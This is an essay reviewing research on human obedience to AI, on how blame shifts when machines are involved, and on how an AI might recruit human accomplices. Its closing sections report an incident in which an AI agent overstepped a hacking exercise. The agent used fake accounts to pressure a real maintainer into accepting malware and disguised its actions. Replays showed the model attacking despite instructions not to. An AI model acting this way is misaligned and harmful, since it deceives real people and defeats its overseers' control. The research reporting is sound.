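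Being in the room may increase obedience to a human more than to a robot. In an experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, either an animated character or a person on a video call gave participants up to 18 stressful and embarrassing instructions, such as to gallop like a horse. About 45% of participants carried out all 18, whether the character or the person gave them. Neither was physically present, so the person lacked that advantage. Physical presence can't explain all of the evidence, though, because Xu and colleagues' participants preferred the human supervisor after only reading an email.

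Those participants were also imagining a job, and people may find it easier to imagine defying a computer than to defy one. Milgram's participants, by contrast, overwhelmingly said they had believed in the experiment, according to Scientific American, and many were visibly distressed. Imagined situations may exaggerate how much less people obey a machine than a human, but people also obeyed the human more in the file and radar tasks, which demanded real effort.

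Another possibility is that machines can get people to start a task but can't keep them at it. Pressing ten buttons takes a few minutes, and the coins task lasted 20 seconds. The largest differences came from long, boring tasks, which gave people plenty of time to question why they were obeying a robot. If so, a robot could more easily get someone to commit a quick wrongful act than to falsify records for hours. Researchers would have to compare short and long versions of the same task to find out.

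Obedience may also depend heavily on legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that someone has the right to give a particular order. *When Humans Obey AI*, which develops a questionnaire on obedience to AI, includes seeing AI as a legitimate authority in its definition of obedience. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments with robots that had mixed results. In one, people were more influenced by whichever teammate had authority, whether human or robot. Another found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and might not accept that it had any right to punish.

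People can also obey a machine because they assume it knows better, even if they don't think it has a right to command them. In an experiment that Science in Poland mentions, a robot directed people to escape a fire through a dark room with no visible exit, and most followed it. This kind of trust is less relevant to a wrongful order, because someone told to shock a stranger or cheat a customer usually knows what the act involves and doesn't need the machine's expertise to judge it.

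It is hard to tell from these experiments whom people thought they were obeying. The robot in the shock experiment followed a script that the researchers had written, and ChatGPT's rule appeared in the researchers' own instructions. Suri and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the rule felt as if it came from a real person and not just a computer system. The average was 2.45 with ChatGPT and only 3.43 with the human rule setter, so even the human hadn't seemed very real to some participants. In both experiments, people may have thought the machine was just passing on the researchers' orders, and orders from researchers are already known to make people feel much less responsible.

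On balance, the evidence suggests that machines have somewhat less authority than people. The shock experiment was too small to rule out a considerable difference, and the coins task may not depend on the rule setter's authority. But many people still obeyed machines. In most of the file-renaming experiments, around half of the participants or more kept renaming files for a robot, and in the shock experiment nine in ten pressed every button on the generator.

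### An experiment that could decide

*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a method that could settle much of this. It uses agents, victims and real shocks, like the earlier experiments on acting under orders, so nobody has to believe a cover story. The agent gets an order on every trial, and researchers can count how many orders each person refuses. That count would show differences that the ten-button procedure misses because it mainly records whether people reach the end.

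In a new version, half of the agents could get their orders from a person and half from an AI system. Both would send the same kind of text message, so neither would have the advantage of being in the room. The researchers would also vary who chose the orders. For half of the agents in each group, the research team would choose every order, and the person or AI would only pass it on. For the rest, the person or AI would choose, and the researchers would make clear that they had no view on whether anyone obeyed.

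Some of the orders should hurt only the agent, such as an instruction to give up a few cents for no reason. Agents should earn nothing for delivering shocks, since otherwise they could be doing it for the money rather than out of obedience.

If people obey machines as they obey people, agents should refuse about equally often in every version. If they refuse the AI more often only when it decides for itself, people in earlier experiments probably obeyed the machine as much as a person because of the researchers behind it. If they refuse the AI more often even when it just passes on orders, that would suggest that people resist taking orders from a machine, no matter who is behind it.

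The harmless orders would help explain any such resistance. If agents also refused harmless orders more often when they came from the AI, the AI would have less authority in general. If they refused only its orders to give shocks, their resistance would be more specific to letting a machine decide who gets hurt. Researchers could test the role of perceived mind directly by varying how much mind the AI seems to have, as Lanz and colleagues did.

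Such an experiment would need around 1,400 agents, 350 in each of the four groups, to detect the effect reliably. This assumes that the AI's disadvantage is about 0.3 standard deviations, as in the volunteering experiment by Xu and colleagues, and that it disappears when the researchers decide the orders. Few laboratories could deliver shocks on that scale, but agents in an online version could take money from another participant instead. That would be far cheaper, though people might obey an order to take a stranger's money more readily than an order to hurt someone.

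## Do others blame people less when a machine was involved?

Someone who follows an AI system's order, or hands it a dishonest task, may hope that other people will blame the machine. That hope makes wrongdoing seem less risky, even if it is mistaken. In the Zurich experiment with human go-betweens, people delegated an unfair decision mainly to avoid punishment. So it matters both how much less people are blamed when a machine is involved and how much less they expect to be blamed.

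When Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office said that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether using a machine does shield people from blame in practice.

### When the machine fails at the job

In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a go-between's would count for another participant, who earned extra money if a randomly drawn answer was right. The go-between was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

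The participant whose money was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. They entered an amount for each possible case (delegating or not, success or failure) without knowing which one had happened.

After a failure, people gave the chooser an average of €1.30 if the algorithm had made the mistake and €0.85 if the chooser had. With a human go-between in place of the algorithm, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a success, delegating to either an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to how much people gave.

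Feier and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that delegating to a machine protects people better than delegating to a person. Delegating to the algorithm saved the chooser 44 cents and delegating to a person saved 10 cents, but the researchers tested each saving separately, not the difference between them. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a difference that large would turn up about one time in five even if the type of go-between didn't matter. The average payment after a failure was also still a reward, so delegating mostly got choosers a larger reward rather than a smaller punishment.

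Nobody in this experiment had done anything wrong, either, and letting an algorithm solve a puzzle in good faith is very different from asking it to lie. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people rewarded delegators less for choosing a machine than for choosing a person.

### When the machine gave the advice

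In the journal version of *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) defend measuring blame with money by arguing that actual punishment deters people more than disapproval does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) also used money, but they studied people who had really been selfish.

Sixty people chose whether to keep all of £4 or give £1.60 of it to a climate charity. Some chose without advice, and others first read a text by a person or by GPT-4 that recommended one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what the advice had recommended and who or what had written it, but didn't see the text. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point spent. A hundred points were worth £4.

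Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 if the advice had recommended that choice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. They spent almost the same amount whether the selfish advice came from the AI (4.33 points) or from a person (4.35). The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends only about a third of a point either way, so this is good evidence that an AI adviser was as useful an excuse as a human one.

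People who chose selfishly lost about 65p to punishment without advice and only slightly less, 52p, after selfish advice. The selfish choice paid £1.60 more than the generous one. Anyone who feared punishment had little reason to seek out selfish advice first, although advice can corrupt people for other reasons, as the die-roll experiments showed.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When someone had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 38 for human advisers and 36 for the AI. So evaluators held people slightly more responsible for following an AI, but didn't punish them more. Leib and colleagues treat the responsibility result as exploratory, and suggest that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment. The two-point difference may also be too small to affect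 how much evaluators pay to punish.

Two other studies found no special leniency towards people who use machines. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran survey experiments about judges who get advice from an algorithm, and found no support for the shifts in blame they had predicted, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. In Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate it was to split £10 in various ways, and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. They rated the same splits as less appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf than when a person had.

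### When the machine chose the crime

People who get advice from a machine still make the decision themselves, whereas *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied who made it. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In the *misuse* version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In the *misalignment* versions, the AI decided by itself to hack them, either because the user had asked it to "generate money quickly" or because it had started seeking power after the user mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign. A further study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

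Participants rated the human and the AI separately from 0 to 100:

| What happened | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
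| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

The first two rows suggest that vague instructions protect people from blame. The user who asked only for money got 50, compared with 87 for the user who spelled out the crime. A dial marked "maximize profit" might protect people in the same way. But the user in the story had no idea that the AI would hack a bank, whereas most people who set the dial probably knew that the extra money would come from false reports. Observers who realised this might be much less forgiving.

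Following a machine's order protected people from blame far less. The human who hacked accounts because an AI said to got as much blame as the one who ordered an AI to do it, and only about 7 points less than the one who came up with the idea alone. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an order, but expect a human to refuse. The study didn't test one human ordering another to hack, so it can't show whether an order from a human would have reduced the blame more.

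These ratings also depend heavily on how the scenario is described. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Defendants might therefore receive less blame if they describe the software in detail.

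It is less clear whether the machine has to be an AI to reduce blame. In Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a driver who had crashed. They rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, when an AI assistant had been active than when it had been switched off, though still far more responsible than the assistant. When the researchers removed the AI label, participants no longer assigned the device any responsibility, but the driver's rating still fell by 17 points. These drops are similar, so any warning device may reduce a driver's perceived responsibility by about as much as an AI does.

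### Judging oneself and judging others

People may be more willing to excuse themselves than others when a machine was involved. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) asked participants to imagine that they or a stranger called Riley had kept $8 of $10 and given a partner $2. The person had first consulted Delphi, a real AI system trained to reflect most people's moral views. Participants judged the choice on scales from −50 (harshest) to 50.

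| Delphi's verdict on the $8 split | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves less harshly than they judged Riley only when the AI had approved of the split. When it had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly. This fits the idea that people blame an AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's.

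In the column for Riley, however, participants judged Riley more harshly for following the AI's approval than for ignoring its disapproval. The evaluators who paid to punish real people were harsher on those who ignored disapproval. Those evaluators had more at stake, so their result deserves more weight, and strangers are probably more forgiving than the Riley figures suggest. The study also didn't compare Delphi with a human adviser, so people might excuse themselves just as readily after a friend's approval.

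The other two studies by Dong and Bocian add little. In one, participants imagined that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian after its owner chose an aggressive driving mode. They judged themselves as the owner only about 3 points more leniently than they judged someone else, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the difference. In the other study, people seemed to extend the excuse to strangers of their own gender, but the published significance tests don't match the averages reported with them.

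In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. Their participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, with no indication of which member was at fault, and divided the responsibility between the two. Only one of the four studies covered both judging oneself and judging others. In that study, people who imagined being on the team gave themselves 56% of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI and 45% when it was a human. People judging someone else gave that person 64% when the teammate was an AI and 55% when it was a human.

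So people took on more responsibility when they worked with a machine. They still favoured themselves over others, by about 8 points with an AI and 10 with a human, which looks like ordinary self-interest rather than something specific to machines. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the extra responsibility partly to people seeing the AI as less free to act on its own judgement. They didn't register their predictions in advance, but all four of their studies gave the same basic result.

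The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Delphi had explicitly approved the selfish choice, while the AI at the bank had only shared the work. When an AI endorses a wrong, people can use its endorsement as an excuse.

### Expected and actual blame

If people accept this excuse for themselves more readily than others accept it for them, some will do wrong expecting leniency they won't get. None of these experiments tested that directly, because none compared the punishment wrongdoers predicted with the punishment others imposed.

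The indirect evidence is mixed. Participants in the puzzle experiment didn't delegate significantly more to the algorithm (56%) than to a person (46%), so if using a machine earns people more leniency, the participants didn't take advantage of it. Those who expected to have made more mistakes delegated more often, which suggests they were mainly trying to get the answers right. In the punishment experiment, evaluators assigned advisers an average of 27% of the responsibility across cases with advice. People in the die-roll experiments had assigned their own advisers almost exactly the same share. The tasks were different, but if people excused themselves much more or much less than others excused them, the two shares should have differed.

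A small addition to the punishment experiment would properly measure the gap between how much people expect advice to reduce their punishment and how much it does. The decision-makers already knew that strangers would see their choice and any advice, and could take up to 60 points from them. The researchers could ask them beforehand how many points they expected to lose with and without the advice, and pay them for accurate answers. Selfish advice saved people about 3 points, so anyone who expected an AI's advice to save them 15 would be overestimating how much others would excuse them.

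People may also want the excuse mainly for their own peace of mind. Hüholt and Szech had participants choose between two real donations, one to protect a single child from malaria and the other to give vitamin A to seven children. The choice didn't affect participants' pay, and no other participant could punish them. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated the decision significantly more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to a person. They also rated AI as better at moral decisions when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real.

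People seem to have talked themselves into trusting the machine because it was convenient. This also fits Tontrup and Sprigman's finding that people who saw ChatGPT as more responsible were more likely to involve it in splitting $10. Leib and colleagues suggest that people might stop using AI to justify selfishness once they realise that others punish selfishness anyway. That could work on people who fear punishment, but it would probably do less to restrain those who have convinced themselves that the machine was right.

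## How readily would people join wrongdoing that an AI system starts?

An AI system pursuing a goal may need a person to do something illegal, such as opening a bank account in a false name. The experiments on cheating and obedience give some idea of how people would respond, but they only partly resemble this situation. Their results carry over only if the person knows the act is wrong, the AI proposes it, the harm is serious, and the person can refuse or report the request.

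### Where the experiments fall short

Someone who doesn't know that an act is wrong hasn't agreed to take part in wrongdoing. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what happens when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, hire people through online job sites. Each worker might see only one harmless-looking piece of the plan. Krook expects a worker's criminal liability to depend largely on what they knew.

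It also matters whether the person or the AI had the idea. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told his companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise". Police arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail, who had a mental illness, brought the plan to the chatbot. His case is therefore evidence about AI encouragement, not about whether people would join a plan that an AI started.

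Few experiments combine an AI's proposal with serious harm:

| Experiment | Did people know it was wrong? | Did an AI propose it? | Was the harm serious? | Could people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues: cheating with a dial | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Leib and colleagues: advice to lie | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lanz and colleagues: unethical instructions at work | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
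| Caspar and colleagues: ordering a robot to give shocks | Probably | No | Brief pain | Yes |
| Grzyb and colleagues: a robot ordering shocks | Unclear | Apparently | Participants believed so | Yes |
| Salatino and colleagues: AI advice to drone operators | Unclear | Yes | Only in simulation | Yes |

None of these experiments meets all four conditions, and if one exists that does, it isn't well known. The robot experiment comes closest, but its participants may have thought they were helping science, and the robot was reading the researchers' script. The published results also cover only what people did when asked, not whether they told anyone afterwards.

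### Reasons to expect people to agree

The first reason is that people do dishonest things for very little money. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job posts that were public on one day that month. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median number of applications was 29. A post offering $12 to $15 for creating Google accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one offering $60 for help with one-time passwords, the codes that confirm a login, drew 79.

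These applications are weak evidence that people will commit fraud for an AI. Applying for a job doesn't show that someone would carry it out, and some applicants may not have recognised the jobs as improper. Only about a third of all the posts came through the channels meant for software, and a person could have been behind any of those. Still, the improper posts easily attracted applicants.

An AI could also leave the dishonest part unsaid, for example by asking for "fifty verified accounts by Friday" without mentioning false names. People who instructed a machine by setting a dial cheated far more than people who had to write out the lie, but the machine did the lying for them. A worker who receives a vague instruction still has to work out what it requires and then do it, so vagueness probably eases the worker's conscience less than it eases the instructor's.

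People may also be more likely to join in when the wrongdoing grows gradually. In the shock experiments, each button gave a slightly stronger shock than the one before, so there was no obvious place to stop. None of the robot experiments compared a gradual approach with a sudden one, so nobody knows how much the steps contributed. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people can lie together, reports that group members influence each other's behaviour over time. An AI partner that cheated a little more each round might influence a person in the same way, but that is a guess.

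Finally, an AI can supply an excuse along with the request. People in the dictator game readily used an excuse that was already available but seldom looked for one. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) reports that charity also makes cheating easier, at least when it costs the cheater nothing. A chatbot that knows something about the person could pick the excuse that suits them best.

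### Higher stakes and visible victims

Most of that evidence concerns acts that do little harm. "Higher stakes" can mean more money for the person who cheats or more harm to somebody else, and separating the two helps in judging whether the evidence extends to serious wrongdoing.

Offering people more money for cheating has little effect on average on how much they cheat. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* reviews several tests. Mazar and colleagues let people shred their answers, then paid them for each puzzle they said they had solved. Raising the rate from $0.50 to $2 slightly reduced cheating, though the change could have been due to chance. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the pay for a die roll and saw no significant difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues, who paid participants in India for coin flips, found that over-reporting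 rose until the rate reached $3 a flip and then fell.

Average cheating can stay flat as rewards grow even when individuals respond in opposite ways. In the same review, Hilbig and Thielmann distinguish "corruptible individuals", who cheat more as the reward grows, from "small sinners", who cheat less. An AI recruiting accomplices would need only the corruptible individuals. Worry about looking dishonest may also hold the average down, since Kajackaite and Gneezy found in 2017 that people lied more for higher pay once they no longer had to fear exposure.

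The largest sums in these experiments are small next to what a fraud can pay. *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* describes one study in which people could gain up to £3 and another with a maximum of £50. They took 31p (10.3% of the maximum) in the first and £3.25 (6.5%) in the second. The studies used different tasks and settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the money.

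Harm to others has a clearer effect, but much depends on how people are told about it. *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) found that people cheated a group more than an individual only when they were told the group's total loss, which they could imagine spread thinly over many members. When they were told the loss to each person, the difference disappeared, and they cheated more when that loss was minor. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* reports a related bias in moral judgement: people, including the victims, rated the same wrong as less severe when it affected several people than when it affected one.

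So having many victims doesn't necessarily protect them. An AI seeking help to defraud a bank's customers could truthfully say that the fraud would take a few cents from each. These results suggest that fewer people would agree to empty one pensioner's account, where the harm would be much clearer to them.

The evidence from real tasks is mostly consistent with this. Human go-betweens carried out a smaller share of requests for full cheating in the tax task, where the Red Cross stood to lose money, than in the die-roll task. But people who earned a few cents for each electric shock still ordered many of them, knowing that another person would feel each one, so a visible victim restrained them only partly. They also knew that a university had approved the shocks, a reassurance that people recruited for a crime would not have.

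These figures may all be somewhat off. In *The truth about lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found substantial signs of publication bias (studies with striking results being more likely to be published) in almost every measure. Journals have since retracted several papers on dishonesty amid allegations of data fraud.

### Law, time and distrust

The law should also deter people, whereas laboratory participants faced no legal risk. If Krook is right about liability, people who knowingly join are the most exposed to prosecution. He would also hold hired workers liable, even without proof of intent, where the risk was common knowledge. Blaming the AI wouldn't help much with public opinion, since observers blamed a person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders as heavily as one who ordered an AI to do it.

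Legal threats deter people less when they don't expect to be caught. In the Zurich experiment, far more dictators handed the unfair decision to someone else when the losing players could punish them. The prospect of punishment did affect their behavior, but they responded by trying to protect themselves from it. Someone who believes that an AI has made a crime untraceable may feel protected already.

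Time to reflect may not reliably protect against wrongdoing. People who settled on a rule in advance were often fairer in bargaining games but less honest in dice tasks. Belgian cadets under time pressure were no more likely to follow bad advice than cadets who had more time. A day to think might help someone picture the victim or plan how to avoid getting caught.

Distrust of machines should also make people less likely to join in, as it seems to have done in the file-renaming and workplace experiments, but only if they know they are dealing with a machine. For these reasons, far fewer people would probably join a serious crime at an AI's suggestion than cheated on a die roll when an AI suggested it. But the danger also depends on how many people the AI can ask.

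### Asking fifty people

Suppose each person an AI approaches agrees with probability *p* = 0.05. This value and those below are only illustrative. Any one person almost certainly refuses, but the chance that all *n* people refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 people, that is 92%.

An AI could approach far more than 50 people. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though many may be inactive. Even if only one person in 1,000 would agree, an AI that asked 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one accomplice. Average willingness is therefore the wrong number to use for any scheme that needs just one helper and can use anybody.

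The chance that any one person agrees is a better estimate of the risk when the scheme needs a particular person, such as the one employee with the key to a server room. Schemes that need several helpers are also harder. If each person has a 5% chance of agreeing (*p* = 0.05), an AI system that approaches 50 people has only about a 10% chance of finding at least five accomplices.

The formula assumes that each person's answer is independent of the others, which would be wrong if some requests put off nearly everyone. If nobody agrees to half of all requests, and each person agrees to the other half with probability 0.10, the average agreement rate is still 5%. But the chance of finding an accomplice among 50 people drops from 92% to about 50%, because asking more people doesn't help when the request is one that everybody refuses.

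Differences between people can work in the other direction. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies and found that people who score high on honesty and humility questionnaires cheat less. This doesn't change the formula if the AI picks people at random, but if it could identify likely accomplices, or let them come forward by answering an advertisement, *p* would be higher than the average.

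### When people can report the request

Each new approach also gives someone a chance to raise the alarm. Suppose that each person reports the request with probability *r* = 0.10, and that a single report ends the attempt. If a person neither agrees nor reports, the AI asks somebody else. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports the request is then *p*/(*p* + *r*) = 0.05/0.15, or one third. The same independence assumption applies.

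| Chance each person agrees | Chance each person reports | Chance of an acceptance before a report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

These figures assume that the AI can keep asking indefinitely. Under that assumption, only the ratio of *p* to *r* matters, so doubling the share of people who report helps as much as halving the share who agree. Reporting may also be easier to change, because a company can put a report button next to a message far more easily than it can make its staff more honest.

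Reports may prevent less than the calculation implies, for two reasons. First, an AI could send all 50 messages at once, and if the wrongful act takes only a few minutes, a report would come too late to prevent it. The chance of finding an accomplice would then be back at 92%, however many people reported. Second, many reports may never reach anyone who can stop the system. If half of them don't, *r* effectively falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the AI succeeds half the time.

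It would therefore be very useful to know how often people report an AI's improper request, and to whom, but the experiments described above provide no estimate. Job sites could roughly estimate the ratio of *r* to *p* for minor fraud by comparing how many people flag a post like the one for Google accounts with how many apply.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

In one recent case, an AI system put pressure on a real person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

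The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair". When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

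The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that several cases had come close to it and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The agent presented the code as legitimate, so this isn't a case of someone declining to join known wrongdoing. The first of the four conditions failed, and the agent's approach depended on that. An AI that can pass off a harmful act as routine doesn't need willing accomplices, so the question becomes how well people spot the deception. One refusal is also too little evidence to estimate how many maintainers would have approved the code. But only a few people could approve it, which made the agent's position much harder than that of an AI that can use anyone.

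The incident also shows why it matters who receives a report. The attempt continued after the public challenge. AISI stopped the runs after its own security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An outsider who complained to the fake accounts, or got one banned, would have left the agent free to make another.

Such behaviour was uncommon but happened more than once. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found actions outside its scope in 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent also acted outside the scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

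Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that experts drew different lessons from this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stressed the human decisions that made the incident possible, since the testers had asked the system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, was more worried that models from several developers keep using methods that nobody authorised.

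The maintainer probably could not have ended the pressure by insisting on being a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in simulation, editing the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in these replays, although it may have suspected a test.

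### When people think they are dealing with a person

The maintainer seemed to be dealing with several people, whereas participants in most of the experiments were told that they faced a machine. Workers on RentAHuman are in a position more like the maintainer's. In the site's records, 300 of the 303 job posts were labelled "human", including every post that came through the channels for software, so an applicant could not reliably tell who or what was hiring.

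Hiding that a short piece of advice came from an AI may change little, since people advised to lie did so about as much whether or not they knew the source. But distrust of machines can't protect people who don't know they're dealing with one. In settings where people obeyed a human supervisor more than a robot, they might obey an AI that passes for human as much as they obeyed the human.

A group of fake people could be even more effective. In the conformity experiment, people often agreed with a human group aloud but not in private, evidently to avoid standing out. People feel little of that pressure from a machine they know is a machine. They might feel it from a set of accounts that seem to belong to different people, although six actors on a video call are harder to defy than a few strangers typing comments.

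Experiments in which people thought they were dealing with other people are therefore often better than experiments with machines for predicting how people would respond to a hidden AI. But they leave out how easily an AI can play a whole group of agreeable strangers, and start again with new ones as soon as somebody becomes suspicious. A human con artist has to find accomplices or spend hours playing every part.
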